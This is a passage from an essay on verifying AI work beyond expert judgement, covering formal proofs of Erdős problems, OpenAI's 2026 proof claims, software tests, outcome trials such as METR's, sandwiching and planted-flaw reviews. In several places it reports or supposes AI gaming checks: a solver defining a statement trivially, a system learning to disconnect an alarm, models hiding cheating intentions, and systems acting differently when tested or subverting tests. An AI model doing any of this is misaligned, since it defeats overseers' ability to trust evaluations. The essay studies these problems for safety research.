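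Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion thread among Lean users, asked whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that someone who cared about Erdős's problems first had to confirm the statement. About three hours after the thread began, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, said that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But he added that Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

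The problem is whether we can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding, for example, distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. In the easier version, 1 counts as a power of each base, so the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Brown's criterion settles this version. If such a list starts with 1, and no number exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1, we can make every positive whole number from it. The numbers before 16, for instance, add up to 26, so 16 is small enough. In the harder version, 1 isn't available, so the list starts with 3, Brown's criterion doesn't apply, and a proof needs another idea.

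Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on Bloom's website. If so, the translation into Lean was accurate, and the mistake was in Erdős's own wording, where no proof assistant could have found it.

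Experts needed only a few hours to see that Aristotle had solved the easier version, so people can sometimes do the work that formal checks leave to them. But the easier version had been in print since 1997, and according to Tao nobody had noticed the consequence of the missing hypothesis until Alexeev used Aristotle. Bloom doubts many people had thought seriously about the problem.

### Short statements and long definitions

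Statements are easier to check than proofs mainly because they are shorter. Suppose a referee has a 99.9% chance of judging each step of a proof or part of a statement correctly, and mistakes are independent. The referee then has about a 61% chance of checking a 500-step proof without a mistake, but a 99% chance of correctly reading a ten-part statement.

Formal checks can spare readers a lot of checking. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 in a document of 249 pages, with a formal proof of each. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, which its staff had helped to formalise. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to rely on that assurance or read the 249 pages, but does have to read the formal statements.

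Much of the advantage disappears when a statement depends on long definitions. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem, can be stated in one sentence: two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal. But Buzzard pointed out in the same thread that Mathlib, the main library of definitions for Lean, contained neither quantity, so somebody would have to define both. A mistake in either definition would change the meaning of the formal statement, and Lean might still accept a proof of it.

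Experts can also overlook the difference between two statements that sound alike. In 1946 Erdős conjectured an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A formal disproof on Reservoir shows that for every constant C, some arbitrarily large sets of points have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs, which is the negation of the conjecture. Another formal version is stronger and requires an exponent that stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The disproof doesn't establish this version, because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. A newspaper could accurately report either theorem as a disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

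The risk is greater still when an AI system writes part of the statement. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, another famous conjecture, is true. The tester writes "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if X" and leaves the solver to define X, expecting "true" or "false". If the solver instead defines X as the Riemann hypothesis, the theorem becomes "the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds", and the kernel accepts a trivial proof of it. Comparator's documentation gives this example and requires an additional check, possibly by a human, whenever a solver fills in a definition.

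Developers increasingly let AI systems translate entire papers into Lean, including the theorems. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it in every case. If they are right, no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text. But this result covers all possible texts, and doesn't establish how hard it is to check one particular theorem.

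### OpenAI's proofs of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for the answer. The claimed proof, produced by an OpenAI model, is that solutions can break down. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that about ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof and that a second model took 17 more to write it in Lean. As of 20 September, its author had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code in a clean environment and confirmed that the theorems matched the official problem.

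Bastounis and colleagues then compared the code with OpenAI's paper and found differences. At one step, the paper claims to control a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem requires five, so it is weaker. At another step, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

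The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it is important to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in other work, because Lean hasn't checked that estimate. The risk is smaller when people start from the formal proof. For Erdős problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof, which Sothanaphan (2026) then translated into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. An error in that translation would not affect the theorem proved in Lean.

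OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was much larger. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, but by late November only about 42% of the main ones did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

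OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

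Reports conflict on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit. Either way, three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the rest a competent reader has checked. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that have no Lean proof.

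Expert review has also been difficult because some of the texts are hard to understand. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A formal proof is most useful in such cases, because mathematicians who can't follow the paper can still learn that the theorem is true, provided they can read its formal statement. Without a formal proof, they have no good way to check an unintelligible paper.

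Later in October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. The company called this part of another Clay prize problem. It left the 1,147-page manuscript with a committee of five physicists, who at first kept it private and later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University, a critic of hype in physics, objected that the theorem establishes only weak existence. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties physicists need. The official problem description does not accept this as a solution unless the author also establishes such properties.

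Lean can't settle the dispute, which isn't about whether the proof is valid. Woit wrote in a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that when the committee assessed the Yang–Mills material, it mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with OpenAI's written claims. This check is useful, and nobody had done it before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper. But the written claims may still differ from the prize problem, so someone has to compare those two. Both sides can at least consult the same short text, which puts them in a better position than two panels who disagree about a thousand outputs.

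In December, OpenAI published six papers, about 465 pages in all, in which it claims to refute the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a long-standing question about shapes that resemble a sphere. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, a Chinese news report, the accompanying Lean proof covers only the central claim that the conjecture is false, and proves it in a different way from the papers. OpenAI also stated that it hadn't run the Lean and Comparator checks when it added the material to its collection, and a Lean proof remains unchecked until someone runs them.

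### Software tests as a weaker check

Most software has no formal proof, so programmers rely on tests. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. As with a proof checker's kernel, a persuasive explanation can't change the outcome. But the suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and a person also had to decide what results to expect.

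Those decisions often go wrong, as OpenAI found with a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 problems taken from real software projects, and an AI system's fix passes if it satisfies the project's tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software developers screen out faulty problems. In February 2026 it reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, even after expert screening.

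Experts also decided which tests were faulty. Engineers compared each test with the problem description and judged whether it required something that the description didn't. Their verdicts are gold labels too, and other engineers might disagree with some of them. Still, their question was narrower than whether a piece of software is good, and other people can inspect the same test and description.

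The audit can't show how many wrong solutions pass. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict. To find tests that are too lenient, auditors would have to examine solutions that passed. Wrong solutions that pass are the error that matters for the ground-truth regress, and systems that learn to satisfy tests are rewarded for producing them. Proof checking avoids the problem of untried inputs, since a theorem about every real number covers all of them, but like testing, it can accept a wrong solution when the specification is mistaken.

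### Proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees from mathematics to AI systems that act in the world. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which provides a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

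In an invented example, an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model consists of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification is that blood sugar must never fall below a certain level. The verifier proves that, if the equations hold, no sequence of meals will lead the system to give too much insulin. Doctors don't have to understand how the system chooses its doses, however complicated it is.

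The main objection is that the equations may be wrong. Perhaps they leave out the effect of a fever, or of a drug that the patient has started taking. The proof would remain valid, but the patient could still be harmed. In pure mathematics, people only have to check that a formal statement means what they intended. A world model also has to be true, which a kernel can't verify. If the developers ask experts whether the model is accurate, they are relying on expert judgement again.

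Proponents reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can give a range for how strongly insulin acts, and a proof that covers the whole range holds for any patient within it. The developers can also monitor the patient and have the pump switch to a simple, cautious routine when the readings no longer fit the model. Scientists can read the equations and test them against data, which they can't do as easily with the billions of numbers inside a neural network. One validated model could also be used with many AI systems.

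This is a good reply for insulin pumps. Doctors know roughly what can go wrong, a wider range reduces performance only somewhat, and a pump can usually switch to its cautious routine before the patient is harmed. The reply is less convincing for an AI system that advises a government or designs new organisms. A range covers uncertainty about factors the modellers included, but not about a factor nobody has thought of. If the range is wide enough to cover almost anything, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action. Monitoring also works only if the model fails visibly while there is still time to intervene.

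The overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues imagine is even harder to formalise. Its conclusion is that the next agent probably isn't scheming, and nobody has yet written a formal statement that captures what this means for a neural network. Part of the evidence would have to come from how such agents behave. Similarly, people eventually have to compare any world model's predictions with what happens to find out whether it is accurate.

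## The reply that consequences in the world can end the regress

People can also check an AI system's outputs directly against what happens. If a system recommends a new valve for a broken pump, an engineer can fit the valve and see whether the pump runs. The engineer doesn't have to understand why the system chose that valve, and a well-written recommendation won't make the pump run any better.

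An outcome check like this has the main advantage of a proof checker, which is that persuasion doesn't affect the result, without requiring a formal specification. Scientists have also repeatedly established things that no expert knew beforehand and no higher authority could confirm, so they must have had some way past the regress.

### How science got past its own experts

The obvious explanation is that some ideas solve practical problems or correctly predict experiments, and others don't. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists gave up the luminiferous aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

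But outcomes can't be the whole explanation, since mathematicians and philosophers have made progress with few experiments or none. Outcomes also reward people for discovering things but not for sharing them. A company that finds a better way to train AI systems can profit from it while keeping it secret.

Peer review gives scientists a reason to publish, because colleagues judge their work and reward it with status. But as a check on truth, it is another expert panel. Researchers who depend on reviewers' approval learn what reviewers like, much as an AI system trained on human approval learns what people like. In some fields this has encouraged p-hacking, or trying one analysis after another until the data seem to support an interesting result.

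Much of science probably depends on good faith instead. People who care about a problem work on it for years and share what they find, including the failures. A dishonest scientist can often invent data with a fair chance of getting away with it, so the system works only if most scientists don't want to cheat. Good faith helps less with honest mistakes, which are what Bowkis and colleagues fear.

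Markets encourage people to predict outcomes early. An investor who backs a new battery will make money only if it works, so the investor has a reason to judge it carefully years before anyone knows whether it does. AI developers could imitate this by training one system to forecast outcomes and rewarding another for ideas that change the forecasts. The forecasts would be available immediately, but developers would still need some real outcomes to keep the forecaster accurate.

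Peer review and markets can both become unreliable if nothing outside them corrects them. Reviewers can come to reward a fashionable style, and traders can bid for whatever they expect other traders to buy. Regularly testing a small number of claims against outcomes might be enough to prevent this, if nobody knows in advance which claims will be tested. The same conjecture is plausible for AI systems, so testers might not need to follow every output to its consequences.

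### Which research has outcomes to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, they check whether a precise measurement has improved, such as how well a language model predicts text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted, how to interpret it and what it predicts. In conceptual research, which includes much of philosophy and speculation about the future, they can only think and argue.

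Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, even though it involves plenty of judgement. He credits this to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. Fields with less of either tend to have more trouble. Neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

Carlsmith's categories depend on the evidence available when people need a verdict. Einstein needed conceptual imagination to develop relativity, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. A forecast of life in 2100 does count, even though it has a correct answer, because nobody can check the forecast today. Research can also change category. Early ideas about deceptive AI systems were mostly theoretical, and some became testable as the systems improved.

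Carlsmith also cautions that scientists built normal science's good record while checking the work of colleagues who were mostly trying to get things right. They have had little practice dealing with deliberate sabotage on a large scale.

### Following a hundred outputs to their consequences

In the earlier audit example, a panel flagged 20 of a thousand outputs, and specialists rechecked a random sample of the 980 that passed. Outcomes can replace this second expert check. Suppose each output recommends a repair for a different pump, and engineers carry out 100 of the 980 repairs, chosen at random.

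If 180 of the 980 are flawed, about 18 of the 100 repairs should fail. If the experts caught every flaw, none should. The testers can estimate the experts' catch rate from the number of failures:

| Failed repairs out of 100 | Estimated flaws among the 980 | Estimated catch rate | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | at least 41% |
| 5 | 49 | 29% | 15% to 55% |
| 18 | 176 | 10% | 7% to 16% |

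A small sample can expose a bad panel but can't show that a panel is excellent. Even if all 100 repairs succeed, nearly 30 of the 980 outputs could still be flawed, and the experts might have caught fewer than half the flaws.

These estimates assume that the sample is random. If the engineers carried out only the repairs they liked best, the results would partly reflect their taste. The estimates still assume that all 20 flagged outputs were flawed. To find out how many were good advice, engineers would have to carry out some of the flagged repairs too, but people are understandably reluctant to act on advice that experts have rejected.

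Outcomes are also imperfect signs of whether an output was right. A pump can break down after a sound repair because of an unrelated fault, or run for a while after a bad one. An outcome check therefore has its own catch rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose that within a month 5% of soundly repaired pumps break down and 90% of badly repaired ones do. The testers would see about 21 breakdowns in the sample if 180 of the 980 outputs were flawed, and 5 if none were. They could still easily tell the two cases apart, but only if they knew roughly how often soundly repaired pumps break down.

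A randomised trial avoids this difficulty. The testers toss a coin for each pump to decide whether it gets the repair the AI system recommends or the usual one, then compare the two groups. Unrelated faults should affect both groups about equally. The testers still won't know which individual repairs were sound, but they will learn whether following the system's advice is better than the usual practice.

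### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, used random assignment to test what happens when researchers carry out AI-generated ideas. In an earlier study, experts had scored ideas for research on language models without carrying them out. Some ideas came from human researchers and the others from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts scored the AI ideas higher.

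For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Humans came up with 19 of the ideas, and the AI system came up with 24. The researchers could choose a topic but not their idea. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Before the experiments | After the experiments |
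|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure that both sets of reviewers used, including novelty and excitement. The human ideas ended up ahead, but that final difference could easily be due to chance when each idea counts as one data point. Si and colleagues found significant differences on most measures when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because each project usually had four or five reviews.

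The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work, and one said that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, they could see that a method hardly improved on a simpler one, or that it needed too much computing power. For most measures, an idea's first score was weakly related to its later one. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed more exciting at first tended to seem less exciting than the others once someone had carried them out.

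The researchers might have spoiled some ideas by changing them. Six AI ideas called for human judges to assess a model's answers, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left out those six, the remaining AI ideas still lost significantly more than the human ones.

This is good evidence that the first reviewers were too generous to the AI ideas, though only for research on new ways of prompting language models. It is a less complete answer to the regress, because experts also gave the final scores, usually after less than an hour with each project. If the reviewers had all shared a mistaken belief about what makes a good experiment, the second round of scores would have contained the same mistake. The experiments made the experts' task easier, because they could see whether a method beat its rivals instead of guessing whether it would.

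Physicists had results from Weber's gravitational-wave detector and still disagreed about what the results meant. Outcomes help most when people agree beforehand on what counts as success.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Time is a simpler outcome than research quality. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI tools helped programmers finish their work sooner. They work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants had contributed to their software projects for five years on average and brought 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI.

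The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Becker and colleagues could compare the two because they assigned tasks to each condition at random.

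The developers reported how long each task had taken. That is easier than estimating how AI affects their work in general, which is the judgement the trial was meant to replace. Most developers also recorded their screens, so the researchers could compare many of the reports with video.

The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues also warned that it might not apply to newer AI systems or to developers less familiar with their code. Even so, the trial shows that skilled people can misjudge an effect on their own daily work, and that measuring outcomes can correct the error.

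### When the outcome measure stops working

METR (2026) tried to update the result in August 2025 with better AI tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The returning developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR doesn't trust these numbers. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If AI saves 90% of the time on the tasks developers hold back and 5% on the tasks they submit, the trial will measure 5%. Lower pay may also have put people off, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to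 say how long any one task had taken.

METR concluded, partly from conversations with developers, that AI was probably saving them more time than before. This is reasonable given which tasks were missing, but the first trial had discredited self-reports as evidence.

In a later METR survey (2026) of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. METR warned that such answers may be too high. Seven people reported gains of tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.

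Another option is to count what people produce. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output there, but not all of his colleagues agree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good as it used to be and no wordier. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI took longer to finish, but they would have seemed more productive to someone counting only lines of code, because they wrote 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast.

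Nobody in these cases was trying to influence the measurement. The problem is worse when developers train an AI system on the outcome itself. A system rewarded whenever a repaired pump's alarm stays silent for a month may learn to recommend disconnecting the alarm. Engineers could catch this by also measuring how much water each pump moves. Carlsmith stresses that training a system on a check is very different from reserving the check to test the finished system. But even a reserved check gradually loses value if developers discard every version of the system that fails it and release the first that passes.

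### Rare and delayed failures

A failure that happens once in 10,000 uses probably won't occur in a sample of 100. Suppose each use has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability that n uses all succeed is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. With 100 trials the limit is 3%, which is why the table of pump repairs gives a catch rate of at least 41% when no repairs fail.

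To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. Running that many trials is practical for a system that sorts email, but not for one that designs research projects. At 103 hours per project, the average in the study by Si and colleagues, 30,000 projects would take about 3.1 million hours. A system with a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 would still fail about 100 times in a million uses.

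The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. If a system gives dangerous advice only when two pumps fail together, and this never happens in the trials, 30,000 successes are no evidence about that situation. The trials would also fail to show how an AI system behaves in later use if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Some outcomes also take years to appear. Carlsmith gives the example of a business strategy, which people can eventually judge by whether it made money, but such results are few and slow to arrive. The delay is a bigger problem with AI because developers keep replacing the systems. If outcomes take two years and a new system arrives every six months, testers will learn how well reviewers caught the errors of a system four generations old, and the current system may make different errors.

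### Harms that nobody can allow to happen

Bowkis and colleagues think outcome checks fail where they matter most. In most fields, they say, later research or the behaviour of a real system eventually reveals mistakes that reviewers missed, and people correct them. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Alignment research lacks "the safe feedback loops" this requires. If developers wrongly conclude that the next agent is safe, they may not find out until they have deployed it.

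By contrast, researchers who want to make AI systems more capable can train a model, measure its performance and try again. If an AI agent gives them bad advice, they usually lose time and money. Karnofsky's King Lear problem prevents alignment researchers from working this way on the question that matters most to them.

Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". In a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, he suggests that a lack of safe outcomes could make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research. He worries that even good alignment research by AI agents may come too late if other agents are making AI systems more powerful much faster.

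Carlsmith agrees that developers can't safely run the final test, and that a mistake in a safety assessment could do far more harm than a failed training run. But he is more hopeful about experimental alignment research, which he counts as normal science. He says alignment researchers have better access to what they study than biologists or neuroscientists do. They can inspect a model's internal workings, change its training and repeat an experiment as fast as computers can run it.

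One of his examples concerns models that cheated on tasks and wrote in their reasoning that they intended to. When researchers trained a model not to express such intentions, it stopped expressing them but continued to cheat. People worry that training on approval will produce this kind of hidden failure, and the researchers found it by looking at what the model did. This was safe because cheating in an experiment does little harm.

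The two views partly agree. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on today's weaker models, and Carlsmith accepts that someone has to combine the experiments into an overall assessment, which he considers partly conceptual work. An experiment can show that a training method halved the rate of cheating in one model, but developers still have to judge whether the method will work on a more capable model in a situation they have never observed.

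They disagree about how much confidence such a judgement deserves. Carlsmith thinks that evidence about safe situations can support predictions about dangerous ones. He can be confident, before handing his acquaintance Bob a butcher's knife, that Bob won't stab him with it. But we have seen many people hold knives, and Bob's good behaviour is probably not a ploy to get one. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people, and Carlsmith himself says that such systems might subvert the tests, which he calls a crucial problem. To predict an AI system's behaviour in this way, testers need tasks they can safely check, and a reason to think that the system's behaviour on those tasks is evidence of how it will behave on the others.

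## The reply that tasks experts can still check can stand in for those they cannot

Because testers can't hire reviewers better than the experts, they can study the problem with less skilled reviewers, who are easy to find. For example, people with no medical training can judge an AI system's medical answers, and doctors can then check their verdicts. These reviewers are in roughly the position experts would be in if AI systems surpassed them, except that doctors can still identify the reviewers' mistakes.

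Testers can also give themselves an advantage over reviewers of any ability by planting a flaw in an output and seeing who finds it, or by giving an AI system a research question that other people have already studied for months without publishing the results. Both methods provide the independent verdict that was missing for the thousand outputs, but the testers are then measuring a substitute for the case that worries them.

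### Non-experts with a capable assistant

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues worked out the details and tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with much debunked research and amateur opinion. The challenge is for people without medical training to get only the good advice from it, without consulting doctors or medical books.

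The non-experts question and adjust the model until they are convinced it is reliable. The experts examine it only after that. If they find it unreliable, the researchers change the method and the non-experts try again. The aim is a method that works in many subjects on the first attempt, before any expert has commented. People supervising a system more able than every expert would need such a method, because nobody could tell them afterwards that they had stopped too soon.

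Bowman and colleagues hired ten people for their experiment, five for each of two tasks. One group answered multiple-choice questions from practice exams, many of which required specialised knowledge. The other group had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, which is too long to read in that time. Participants answered 100 questions with the help of a chat model that often made mistakes, and then another 100 on their own. The researchers scored the answers using answer keys instead of experts.

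| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, the average participant gained 18 percentage points on the exams and 28 on the stories. People may have gained more on the stories because they could ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the text. They had less to check against on the exams. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

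The expert scores in the last row don't come from this experiment, and the 90% is only an earlier team's guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve. Bowman and colleagues also left out one participant from each group who scored higher alone (84% and 89%) than the model did. Leaving them out is reasonable because they didn't perform below the model, but it gives fewer chances to see the model's help fail.

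A more important departure from Cotra's plan is that participants saw the correct answer after each question. This helped them learn which tactics worked, but it removed the hardest part of the task, which is knowing without being told when a method is good enough. Their confidence would have been a poor guide, because rechecking only the doubtful answers would have missed most of the mistakes. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and 81% of those answers were right, which leaves about 16 of the roughly 22 mistakes. On the stories, about 11 of the 14 mistakes came with the highest confidence.

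A sandwiching experiment also works only while the model is worse than the experts. As models improve, testers have to find harder tasks or better experts, and eventually they may run out of both.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later attempts to give the weaker reviewer more useful help. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Judges have decided more accurately after a debate than after hearing one system argue for a randomly chosen side, and two teams found that judges' accuracy rose as the debaters became more capable. In prover–verifier games, developers train one system to write solutions that a weaker one can check.

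Recchia and colleagues warn that debate may work less well on harder problems, where the systems may struggle to explain how they reached an answer. They also point out that most of these experimenters recorded only whether the judge reached the right verdict, so a judge who rejects a faulty proof because of a valid step is still scored as correct.

### Flaws that testers put there

To find out whether reviewers notice the actual error, testers have to know what it is. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk for other researchers, Jan Leike says he wants test tasks that come from the real world, are too hard for people to judge unaided, and have a known answer. Real-world tasks that hard usually don't have a known answer. His solution, which he credits to his colleague William Saunders, is to take a real answer and damage it.

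The testers start with a question someone asked a chatbot and the chatbot's reply. They copy the reply and add a flaw to the copy, either by hand or with an AI system. They can discard any flaws that people find too easily. Each reviewer sees only one version, either the original or the flawed copy, chosen at random. Some reviewers work alone, and others have an AI assistant. The testers count how many reviewers in each group find the flaw.

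The testers know the copy is worse than the original because they planted flaws in it, but they don't know whether the original was sound. If a reviewer objects to the original, the objection may be a false alarm or may point to a real flaw the testers didn't know about. The trial can therefore measure how often reviewers catch planted flaws, but it can't cleanly measure how often they raise false alarms.

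The catch rate depends on the mix of errors as well as on the reviewers, so discarding the easy flaws also lowers it. The figure is useful for Leike's purpose, which is to compare two ways of reviewing the same flaws, but it doesn't estimate how many errors reviewers catch in general.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used planted flaws to test a model that criticises summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. Each person wrote an honest summary and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Hired reviewers then listed every problem they found in a summary, and half of the reviewers could see eight criticisms from the model being tested.

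Reviewers who saw the model's criticisms listed about 50% more flaws. They found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for reviewers working alone. But these figures don't show that the help was good, because the reviewers might have accepted bad criticisms. The planted flaws provide better evidence. Reviewers found 45% of them with help and 27% without, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

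The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' other complaints were fair. They accepted 71% of the complaints from reviewers who had help and 73% from those who didn't, so the help doesn't seem to have made reviewers more gullible. But these verdicts are also gold labels, and they come from people judging criticism of their own work.

Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws, although Saunders and colleagues had told them to take enough time to cover every possible criticism at least nine times out of ten. The reviewers weren't specialists, but they only had to compare a summary with a text in front of them.

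Recchia and colleagues released harder material of this kind as FindTheFlaws, five datasets with worked solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Some of the flaws in these solutions are mistakes that AI systems made on questions chosen to trip them up. Experts wrote others, or checked and sometimes rewrote flaws that a model had inserted on request. The expert's note on each flaw lets testers see whether a reviewer has found the right one. Part of the programming set consists of arguments that reach the correct verdict on a program but get its errors wrong.

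The answer keys depend on expert judgement, and the experts were selective. They marked 222 of the 319 medical items as reliable, meaning that the question and the possible answers were unambiguous, and approved 120 of the 192 Lojban items. Recchia and colleagues ignored any sentence without a majority verdict in the solutions that experts labelled sentence by sentence.

People who build an answer key are right to leave out disputed items, but fuzzy tasks consist largely of such items. So the more testers trust their answer key, the less their test is likely to resemble the tasks on which Bowkis and colleagues expect human judgement to fail.

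### Planted flaws and natural ones

An audience member at Leike's talk pointed out that editing a reply may leave traces unrelated to the flaw, such as a slight change of style. Reviewers might then detect the editing instead of the error.

Leike agreed that the flaws should come from a "natural distribution", so that they resemble errors that occur unprompted. He said that removing the traces could be quite hard, and that how much they would matter in practice was an open question. He also raised a further difficulty, which is that a reviewer could ask the AI assistant whether a reply looks as if somebody had told an AI system to insert a flaw, and the assistant might be able to tell.

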